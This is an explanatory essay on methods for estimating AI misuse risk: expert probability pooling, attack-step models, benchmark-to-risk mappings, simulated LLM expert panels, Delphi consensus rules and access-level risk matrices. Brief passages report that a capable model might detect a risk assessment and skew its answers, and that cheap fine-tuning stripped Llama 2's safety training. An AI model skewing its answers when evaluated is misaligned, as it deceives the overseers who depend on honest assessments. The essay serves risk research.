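When organisers have no track record for weighting the experts, they have to choose a type of average, and the choice can change the conclusion. Suppose three experts put the chance that publishing a certain model leads to a major attack within a year at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 3.7 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the cube root of their product and converts the result back to a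 probability. The odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.1111, the cube root of their product is about 0.0104, and the pooled probability is 1.03 per cent. The table also shows what happens when one expert's estimate changes.

| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.34% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.22% |

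Taking the arithmetic mean amounts to assuming that one of the three experts is right and that each is equally likely to be. The highest answer accounts for about 90 per cent of the result. This suits a decision-maker who worries that the alarmed expert has seen something the others missed, but it also lets one respondent who is careless or pushing a cause set the group's answer.

The median protects against a respondent who gives an extreme answer, because it ignores how far the outer answers lie from the middle. But this also means that a lone outlier with excellent evidence has no more influence than one whose answer is unfounded.

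Pooling by odds compares probabilities by their ratios, so it treats 0.1 per cent as about as far below 1 per cent as 10 per cent is above it. One advantage is that if all three experts learn the same fact and double their odds, the pooled odds also double, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean. But a very low answer can shift the result as much as a very high one, and if one expert answers zero, the pooled probability is zero regardless of the other answers.

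A government that refused any release with more than a 2 per cent chance of a major attack would block this one if it used the arithmetic mean, but allow it under either of the other two rules. For rare disasters the arithmetic mean seems the safer default, because a very low estimate can't cancel out a high one. Whatever the rule, organisers should choose it before they see the answers. They should also publish the individual estimates, because a mean of 3.7 per cent doesn't show whether the experts all gave that figure or disagreed as widely as these three.

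### Splitting a scenario into steps

Experts who disagree by a factor of 100 may be imagining different attacks. One remedy is to describe a single attack in detail, split it into steps and ask experts about each step. Murray, Barrett and their co-authors, all of SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, borrow this approach from nuclear safety. Their basic formula for the expected harm in a year multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

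In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by a fifth, the total would more than double, to about $104 million. An expert might well agree to each of the four small increases but say no when asked directly whether AI doubles the harm.

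An attacker may need to get into a network, run malicious code, gain an administrator's privileges and copy files. An expert estimates the chance of each step, assuming the previous one worked, and the analyst multiplies the estimates to get the attack's chance of success. If either of two independent routes would be enough, the analyst multiplies their chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. Routes that work 30 and 20 per cent of the time therefore give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 per cent.

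Small errors in estimating each step compound along a chain. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give an overall chance of 11 per cent, while ten at 85 per cent give 20 per cent. With finer steps, modellers are also more likely to leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the whole. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can reasonably estimate it.

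The order of pooling also affects the result. Suppose one expert gives each of an attack's two steps a 90 per cent chance of success and another gives each 10 per cent. If the analyst averages the experts' estimates for each step first, both steps get 50 per cent and the attack has a 25 per cent chance of success. If the analyst first multiplies each expert's estimates, the results are 81 and 1 per cent, which average 41 per cent. SaferAI's team also keeps each expert's estimates together. Its computer simulation repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the harm. The results form a distribution that includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

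The team also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice false figures. It falsified three of twelve probabilities for an attack without AI, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. For example, the team had raised one probability from 50 per cent to 85, and the reviewer suggested about 60. This is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer, who had been warned.

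### From benchmark scores to probabilities

An access decision depends on what attackers would do with a model, but capability tests show only that it can solve certain puzzles. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked experts to estimate risk from benchmark results. It used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles whose difficulty is measured by the fastest human team's solving time. The researchers picked five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

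The experts considered a scenario in which a criminal group has already tricked its way into a large American company and now has to create working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 per cent. For each puzzle, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one the group's AI model could solve, and estimated the chance of success with that model's help. These estimates are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else is true. Biosecurity researchers have also used conditional forecasts to study what safeguards would achieve.

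The researchers invited 20 people and 11 accepted. Some dropped out and two misread the question, so the published answers come from seven experts on the easiest puzzle and five on the third. The experts worked in two groups during a two-hour online workshop. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle, which is very little time for such a question: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

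The combined estimates rose from the 25 per cent baseline to between 30 and 35 per cent with the models available in early 2025, and to between 40 and 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The two groups differed sharply. One thought that an AI able to solve hard puzzles would make up for the limited skills of many criminals. The other thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so an AI that scored highly on puzzles would give criminals little help.

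The individual answers suggest that this split opened early. On the easiest puzzle, one expert first said 75 per cent and came down to 30 after the discussion, which left all seven between 25.5 and 30. On the second puzzle, the groups' answers averaged 43 and 27 per cent before either group had discussed it. The first discussion may have caused this difference, or the groups may have contained different kinds of people, and three or four experts per group are too few to tell. The experts also made different assumptions about whether the model had to solve a puzzle once or reliably. Later studies removed this ambiguity by specifying more than nine successes in ten.

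With a mapping like this, an analyst can look up a new model's estimated risk from its score without consulting the experts again. This is useful when scores rise quickly, as they have on Cybench, where GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the puzzles in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent in 2025. But the mapping stops being informative once models can solve every puzzle, which is when risk estimates are most needed.

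The researchers also assumed that the attacker has full use of the model, either through its downloaded weights or by defeating its safeguards, and deliberately left out the chance of obtaining that access. Their figures therefore apply fairly directly to an open-weight release, but for managed access someone would still have to estimate how many attackers get past the vetting.

### Nine experts and 50 estimates each

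Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) then used the full method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack and asked a human panel to assess one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The model had ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. The experts then revised their answers after an online discussion led by superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments).

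The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The disagreement still affects the result, because the quantities multiply everything else. In the human panel's distribution of total harm, a minority of high values raised the mean above the range that contained the middle half of the results, much as the answer of 10 per cent raised the average in the pooling example.

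Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as people might if they knew their peers disagreed with them. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave a figure for an AI-assisted attack that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability. Fatigue would explain both, though there is no way to confirm this from the study.

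Repeating this for all nine attacks would have taken thousands of estimates, so the team used a language model to simulate the experts and had one human specialist review the results. Estimated harm was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI in seven of the nine models, and lower in two. At least part of the decrease in those two was an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers an average even if the best guess stays the same. Under the team's formula for quantities, (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6, a best guess of 2 has a mean of 4 with a range of 1 to 15, but a mean of 2 with a range of 1 to 3. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

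### Language models as panellists

A simulated panel usually consists of one language model that answers the same question several times under different instructions, for example once as a malware analyst and once as a compliance officer. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated the whole procedure, including a mediator that summarises the answers and arguments before the next round. A study that takes months with people then becomes practical to repeat whenever the evidence changes.

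The first test used questions with known answers. The simulated experts were given the scores of various AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with one score missing, and had to estimate it. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. Their estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest of the three open-weight models tested, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench.

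Lorenz and Fritz then removed information to see what the estimates depended on. Without the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another benchmark, CyberGym. Nearly all of the improvement came from the systems' names. The panels evidently drew on what the language models had absorbed about which systems are strong. That knowledge is legitimate, but it is more about AI products than about attacks.

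The stated ranges did worse than the point estimates, containing the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The personas also added little variety. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after mediation, while the same persona on different language models still differed by 4.4. Five personas are closer to one expert asked five times than to a panel of five, so an organiser who wants real disagreement would do better with several language models.

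Lorenz and Fritz also reran three human studies with simulated panels. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average within 5 points of those from the less cautious human group, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, which were 12.8 points from the same group's. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' probabilities were close to the human medians, but their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts differed from the human ones.

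In the third study, a 2019 elicitation using Cooke's method, 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the two language models' simulated medians were about 65 millimetres, while the specialists' median was 120. Weighting the specialists by performance instead of equally barely changed that median. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

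### What agreement with a human panel proves

Close agreement shows that a simulated panel can reproduce what a particular group of people would say when given the same briefing. An organiser could use such a panel to test the wording of questions, or to fill in the less important parts of a large model and save the human experts for the rest.

Agreement between simulated and human panels doesn't show that either is right. Language models learn from the reports and articles that experts write and read, so both panels can make the same mistake. Some of the agreement also comes from the briefing. Both kinds of panel started from the same 25 per cent baseline on the malware question, so anyone who adjusted it modestly would have ended up near everyone else. Lorenz and Fritz found that simulated and human panels agreed best near known baselines and diverged on long extrapolations, where decision-makers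 most need help.

An AI model's agreement with one group of human experts proves even less when the human groups disagree with each other. On malware, GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to those of the less cautious group, whereas those of SaferAI's simulated experts were closer to those of the more conservative humans. Agreement on probabilities can also hide large differences in estimated harm. In the ransomware study, SaferAI's simulated panel stayed within 6 per cent of the human estimates of probability on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Over the whole model, the increase in harm based on the human panel's estimates could be more than ten times as large as that based on the simulated panel's.

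Comparing simulated panels with human ones can still reveal faults in the questions. The ransomware briefing listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five personas in each simulated panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 per cent of the human median. They looked for the ambiguity because the simulated answers differed from the human ones. Without a human panel's answers, the mistake could easily have gone into the risk model.

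Some participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were wary of simulated experts because the method is new and has little empirical validation. There was also strong interest in testing it, because few people know both AI and a field such as virology. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since developers would be using AI systems to estimate the danger of similarly built AI systems. A more capable model might detect that it is part of a risk assessment and skew its answers. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel's estimate less than a human panel's, even when it is equally accurate.

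Organisers could partly test whether a simulated panel is as reliable as a human one by asking both to predict the results of the same uplift study before they come out. If the simulated panel did as well as the specialists on several studies, organisers would have good reason to trust it on similar questions. The human predictions need checking too, because experts' past forecasts about AI have often been wrong.

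## When has a panel reached consensus?

Organisers can average a panel's probabilities whether or not its members agree. With ratings, they often declare consensus on some of the items. Whether an item qualifies depends on the consensus criterion, the numerical rule for deciding whether the panel agrees. In the hypothetical Delphi on withholding a model's weights, 17 of the 20 experts (85 per cent) ended up supporting an outside test, which counts as consensus under an 80 per cent rule but not under a 90 per cent rule.

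### Percentages, spread and stability

Most of the evidence on how researchers choose consensus rules comes from health, where Delphi studies are common. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies published between 2018 and early 2021. Of these, 81 per cent defined consensus by percentage agreement, meaning that a minimum share of the panel had to give a certain rating. The cut-off was usually 70, 75 or 80 per cent, but ranged from 40 to 100. Studies with the same cut-off could still count agreement differently. On a five-point scale, some counted only people who chose a single score, such as 5, while more combined neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 5.

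There is no standard cut-off for consensus. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus studies, suggests that a panel on infection control in surgery might want a high cut-off because mistakes are dangerous, while a panel on research priorities could accept a lower one. On AI access, a high cut-off helps whichever side opposes the statement being voted on, so it does not always favour caution. Under a 90 per cent rule, three opponents of publication in a panel of 20 can prevent consensus on "publish the weights", but three supporters can also prevent consensus on "withhold the weights".

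Some rules also limit dissent. Under the rule called "70/15" in the ACCORD guide, at least 70 per cent of the panel must rate an item as important and fewer than 15 per cent as unimportant. In the RAND/UCLA method, doctors rate the appropriateness of a treatment on a nine-point scale. A treatment with a median rating of 7 or more counts as appropriate, unless over a third of the panel rated it 3 or lower, which makes it uncertain. In a panel of 13, five such low ratings would make it uncertain. These limits make sense where a minority may have noticed a danger that the rest missed.

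Other rules limit how far apart the answers may be, for instance by requiring a narrow interquartile range. A panel can meet these rules whether or not its answers are favourable.

Stability concerns how much the panel's answers change between rounds. One study in the ACCORD guide divided a nine-point scale into thirds. It counted a change as meaningful only if the median moved to another third and more than 15 per cent of the participants' scores did too. The organisers would stop once at least three-quarters of the items showed no meaningful change. A panel that splits ten against ten in two successive rounds is stable but has not agreed. Stability is still a useful check on agreement, because a majority in one round may disappear in the next. Only 9 per cent of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed used stability to decide when to stop, while 30 per cent stopped after a preset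 number of rounds. Organisers who drop an item as soon as the panel agrees on it, as in the study of biological weapons by Sabra and colleagues, can't check whether that agreement lasts.

### Two panels of ten

Suppose two panels of ten rate the statement "weights should be withheld until an outside test is passed" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One panel, mostly supportive, answers 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5. The other, mostly neutral, answers 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4.

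The table applies four rules to both panels. The last, from an MIT-led study of AI risks, requires at least 90 per cent of the ratings to lie within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it.

| Rule | Supportive panel | Lukewarm panel |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% rate it 4 or 5 | Passes (80%) | Fails (20%) |
| At least 70% rate it 4 or 5, and under 15% rate it 1 or 2 | Fails (80% and 20%) | Fails (20% and 10%) |
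| Interquartile range of 1 or less | Passes (1) | Passes (0) |
| MIT rule | Fails (80% within one point, 40% on the median) | Passes (100% and 70%) |

The supportive panel has a median of 4. Only four members chose 4, and although eight are within a point of it, the two opponents are not. The lukewarm panel has a median of 3, which seven members chose, and the other three are within a point of it. Under the MIT rule, the lukewarm panel has therefore reached consensus and the supportive panel has not, even though eight of the ten supportive panel members want to withhold the weights, compared with two of ten on the lukewarm panel.

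A panel can reach consensus on a proposal without supporting it. The lukewarm panel agrees closely, but on a neutral answer. A press release saying that its experts "reached consensus on withholding weights" would be statistically accurate but would mislead readers about the policy. The MIT rule suits the ratings its designers used it for, which were of how vulnerable or responsible someone is. On such a scale 3 means "moderately", and close agreement on "moderately" is a real finding. For a proposal that somebody might adopt, readers mainly want to know how many people are for it and how many are against. The safest course is to publish the full distribution of answers, which takes one line for ten people.

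### Why the rule has to come first

An organiser who saw the supportive panel's ratings before choosing a consensus rule could report consensus or a lack of it, and give a respectable reason for either. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, warned that without a public analysis plan, researchers can search their data for consensus and report it selectively. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that has spent a year on a study will naturally find a rule that gives a clear result more sensible than one that doesn't.

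Many Delphi studies don't report defining consensus in advance. Diamond and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. According to the review's abstract, researchers declared consensus in 86 of them but had set a threshold beforehand in only 42 of those 86. Later practice was not obviously better. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, 36 per cent of the studies reported fixing the definition in advance, 3 per cent fixed it afterwards, and the rest didn't make the timing clear. Some of these teams may well have chosen their rule early without reporting it, but readers can't tell. MacFarlane and Zierhut (2025), in *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, list 11 consensus studies from one small field. Five reported no stopping rule, and one of those five reported only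 that "strong agreement" had been observed.

The cut-off is only part of what organisers need to fix. They also have to choose the scale, since Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which a 75 per cent cut-off produced the least consensus on a five-point scale and the most on a nine-point one. (The experimenters counted a different number of scores as agreement on each scale, which may explain much of the gap.)

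Whoever runs the panel must also decide whose answers count. Suppose 14 of 20 experts (70 per cent) support an item. If two of the other six drop out before the next round, support rises to 14 of 18, or 78 per cent, and the item passes a 75 per cent rule although nobody has changed their mind. Leaving two neutral answers out of the total would have the same effect. Among the health studies whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19 per cent fewer participants than the first, and people with minority views may be the most likely to leave.

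Telling the panel how close it is to the cut-off can also affect the result. In another experiment that Schifano and Niederberger describe, participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed agreement above 75 per cent. Below that level, some seemed to deliberately answer against the majority. Organisers should therefore publish the rule in a protocol, but it is less clear that they should remind panellists of it in every round.

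Reporting guidelines now cover most of this. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, set out a 35-item checklist for health research. It asks researchers to define consensus, explain why they chose that definition, and say whether items that met it stayed in later rounds. An older guideline, CREDES, is stricter about timing. Its checklist, reproduced in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, calls for a criterion set in advance, unless the study is exploratory, and a plan for what to do if the panel doesn't meet it. A third guideline, DELPHISTAR, also covers the social sciences, so it probably fits studies of AI policy best. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology* checked 86 studies by ear, nose and throat specialists against DELPHISTAR and found good completeness in only three.

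The guideline writers used different rules in their own Delphi studies. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* reports that DELPHISTAR kept the items that at least 75 per cent of its panel rated 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. ACCORD required at least 80 per cent of its panel to agree or strongly agree in at least two rounds. One ACCORD item, on describing the role of patients and the public, failed because it got 87.5 per cent in the first round but only 73.1 in the second and 76 in the third. It would have passed with a cut-off of 70 per cent, the most common in Schifano and Niederberger's review. The steering committee then voted 11 to 0 to restore the item, partly because involving patients is becoming standard in some kinds of consensus study. That may have been the right decision, but the panel didn't make it. Readers can tell this only because Gattrell and colleagues set the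 threshold beforehand and reported that they overrode the result.

### The MIT study of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from biased decisions to AI-enabled weapons. The study appeared in June 2026, but its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, so the panel was judging an earlier generation of models. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds.

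To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public sign-up form for experts, and approached others through professional networks. It could track responses only for the database and the nominations. It invited 826 people through those two routes, and 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. The public form and the networks probably supplied about 100 of the panellists, but the team could not calculate a response rate for them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

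The panel was 68 per cent male, and 79 per cent of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Of the 227 who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at leading AI companies. The last two numbers matter because the panel later assigned most of the responsibility to AI developers and governments.

Experts rated only the risks on which they said they had relevant knowledge, except in one question about their top concerns. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34, for environmental harm, to 163, for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. This is a sensible way to use specialists, but it means that no severity estimate comes from all 272 experts. This selection may also have raised the estimates, if people tend to specialise in the risks that worry them.

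Between rounds, the experts saw one another's comments and charts of the group's answers, along with summaries that a language model had helped to write. The survey form was pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers. This saved time in a very long questionnaire, but an expert who clicked through without thinking would have looked the same as one who had reconsidered and kept their answers. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which experts changed their answers less often when they could see their earlier ones, though it found no effect on the final level of consensus.

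### Estimates of catastrophe

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

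Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists four of the highest-rated risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident, such as deception or weapons design. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
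|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigations, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent, and no risk fell below 5 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues did not apply their consensus rule to any of these figures, because a rule for single ratings doesn't suit answers in which each person spreads 100 points over several levels. That is reasonable, but it means "18 of 24" describes averages on which the panel may not have agreed. They report that the experts differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, the 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent shows how precisely the study estimated the average, but gives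 little direct information about how far apart the experts were. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in this risk rated it, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average of 21.5 per cent. Many experts must have given figures well below the average, and some far above it.

The word "catastrophe" also covers events of very different severity, such as a $100 billion loss spread over five years and a million deaths. Two experts who both answered 20 per cent may have been thinking of different events. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They use 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it.

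It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 figures, because the risks are not independent and some overlap. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". Treating the risks as independent would turn 18 chances of 10 per cent into an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

The question about top concerns, which everyone answered, showed little agreement. Each expert picked up to three of the 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8 per cent of the panel picked it, about twice the 12.5 per cent that random picking would produce.

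### Why agreement clustered at the extremes

The consensus rule did apply to two other sets of ratings, which used a scale of 1 to 5 to measure how vulnerable various groups and industries are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. The public and people who use AI had the highest vulnerability ratings, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) got similarly high ratings for responsibility. The industries rated most vulnerable were information, finance and national security.

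The panel reached consensus much more often at the ends of the scale. It did so in 81 per cent of cases where the median rating of a group's vulnerability was 5, compared with 14 per cent where the median was 3.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. For the median to be 5 on a five-point scale, more than half the panel must have answered 5, so the panel already has most of the 60 per cent it needs on the median. A median of 3 does not require that much agreement. The ratings 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 have a median of 3, though only two of the ten panellists chose it and the ratings are spread evenly across the scale.

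The 90 per cent condition has the opposite effect. Around a median of 5, only 4 and 5 count as close, whereas around a median of 3 the scores 2, 3 and 4 all do. How much of the clustering is due to arithmetic therefore depends on which rule the team used, and the study is inconsistent about this. The methods section requires more than 60 per cent on the median, a supplementary file requires more than 50, and the figure captions mention only the 90 per cent condition. If the captions are right, the agreement at the top of the scale is more impressive than it looks, because the test was harder to pass there. The choice between 50 and 60 per cent can also change a verdict, since a panel of ten with six people on the median passes at "more than 50" but fails at "more than 60". The team published its data, so readers can recalculate any result they doubt.

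Other reasons have nothing to do with the rule. Almost any large attack or failure would hurt ordinary people, so few experts had reason to give the public a low rating. Middling cases leave more room for disagreement. Saeri and colleagues think the disagreement over moderately exposed industries reflects uncertainty about how adopting AI will affect them. Some categories also combined unlike things. "Infrastructure providers", for example, included both companies that rent out computing power and companies that supply data. People can also choose a 3 to avoid committing themselves, though this survey offered "don't know" as well.

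### Disagreements about facts and about duties

Saeri and colleagues consider disputes over vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to what. They consider disputes over responsibility largely normative. Their example is whether companies that provide computing power should answer for harm caused by many AI agents interacting. Measurement would not settle this question, because the answer depends on how much blame one thinks a distant cause deserves and where legal liability ought to lie.

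The distinction is useful, and it matches the one between estimating a risk and deciding how much risk to accept. But the survey's definition of responsibility blurs it by combining obligation (who should act), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). The experts gave one rating for all three, though capability and causal influence are mostly factual questions. An expert who thinks cloud companies could easily prevent a harm but have no duty to do so might answer 3, and so might one who thinks they have a strong duty but no means of carrying it out.

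The written comments on discriminatory AI show both kinds of disagreement. One expert compared a general-purpose model to a knife, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers more than users for stabbings, manufacturers would end up making blunt knives. The same expert saw no basis for holding infrastructure providers responsible. Another replied, in effect, that cloud platforms decide which models and bias checks their customers get, and at what price, and that many developers just switch on the platform's check and trust it. Evidence could show how often developers do that, but not whether the platform should then be liable. Separate ratings for the three parts of responsibility would have helped show how much of the dispute was factual, but they would have lengthened a survey that was already about as long as experts would tolerate.

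### Questions the survey left out

The fall from about 22 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities is weak evidence for restricting access, though it is the result most likely to be cited for doing so. The survey deliberately described pragmatic mitigations in one sentence because the team feared that details would steer the answers. One expert may therefore have pictured companies withholding weights, another better filters on public chatbots, and a third stricter liability laws. Saeri and colleagues also point out that the highest risks may have fallen furthest simply because they had the most room to fall.

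The researchers say they did not ask which mitigations would work or which ones anyone should adopt. The risk categories also do not separate hosted models from downloadable ones, or public users from vetted ones. The study therefore ranks risks without endorsing any rule about access. People can cite the 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks to argue for closed weights, or the 18 per cent for power centralisation to argue for open ones, since closed models may leave more power with a few companies.

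The wording on the project's website is less careful on this point. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that experts "point to three implications": stronger controls, enforceable rules in place of voluntary action, and international coordination with structural reform. The panel never voted on these proposals in the survey, so the implications are the research team's own conclusions from the ratings. Some panellists did argue for such measures in their comments, and a majority may well support all three.

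## How do experts judge risk at different levels of access?

Unlike the MIT survey, several smaller studies examined how risk changes with the depth of access to a model. Two of them present their results as a matrix that gives each combination of access type and risk type a rating, such as "low" or "high". The matrices look alike, but "high" means something different in each.

### Seven levels and six risks

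The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in Silicon Valley, published the older matrix in December 2023 in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023). The report draws on about six months of expert interviews, a survey of people at AI companies, think tanks, governments and universities, and closed working group meetings. Brammer names 15 contributors, while others preferred to stay anonymous. Members of the group did not necessarily endorse everything in the report.

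The group divided access into seven levels. At level 0 only the developer can use the model, and at level 1 the developer also publishes a technical paper about it. At level 2 a "query" API returns only the model's answers, and at level 3 a "modular" API also gives researchers some information about the model's components or training. At level 4 ("gated") users can download the model after registering or applying, and at level 5 they can download it freely. At level 6 the developer publishes every component.

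Among the six risks, a "race to the bottom" means that developers cut corners on safety to keep up with rivals. A "capability overhang" is an ability the developer did not foresee. "Compliance failure" means that nobody can enforce the rules or terms of use, and "human out of the loop" means that a model acts, improves itself or copies itself without a person checking.

| Risk | 0: closed | 1: paper | 2: query API | 3: modular API | 4: gated download | 5: free download | 6: fully open |
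|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
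| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Five of the six risks are rated highest at level 6. The exception is the risk that a model reinforces social biases, whose rating rises and falls across the levels. It is highest for a query API because biased answers could reach millions of users who cannot see how the model works. Deeper access makes biases easier to find, but once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't make them replace it with a corrected version.

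Two risks besides bias also dip between level 1 and level 2, although Brammer writes that only the bias risk fluctuates. These dips come from treating the levels as alternatives, but a developer that offers an API has often published a paper as well, and rivals still know whatever they learned from the paper.

The evidence behind the ratings varies a lot. For malicious use, Brammer cites researchers who spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. This experiment is good evidence about published weights, but its result doesn't depend on the developer publishing everything else. A model with public weights and secret training data belongs at level 5, where the matrix rates malicious use medium-high, yet the experiment suggests it should have the same rating as level 6.

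For other risks, the group had little or nothing to cite. No known study had found a model taking the human out of the loop as the group defined it, so those ratings are its best estimate from experience. The capability overhang ratings rest partly on the group's consensus, and those for a race to the bottom assume that the winner takes the whole market. Brammer also notes that unknowns raise the risk ratings. This is cautious, but it means a high rating can reflect a lack of evidence.

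The human-out-of-the-loop ratings are probably the most outdated. Customers now run hosted models as agents that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, so a panel today might not give both kinds of API the lowest rating.

The working group settled the matrix through many rounds of debate and revision. Brammer doesn't describe a vote or scoring rule, and the matrix shows only one colour per cell, so a reader can't tell whether everyone thought a cell was "medium-high" or half the group wanted "medium" and the other half "high". The matrix also leaves out the benefits of access, so it can't show how open a model should be.

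### When more access makes tests better

Giving outside evaluators deeper access can also lower risk, because they then miss fewer dangers. A 2023 study by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated what access researchers need to study advanced models. Charnock and colleagues cite it to support their points that testers can interpret a company's results more accurately if they can control how the model selects words, and that training a model towards goals they choose helps them find hidden abilities.

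Testers with shallow access can miss dangers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer each time it is asked a certain question. Testers who ask 500 times have a 61 per cent chance of never seeing that answer (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), while a public that asks 100,000 times will see it about 100 times. Testers who can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear.

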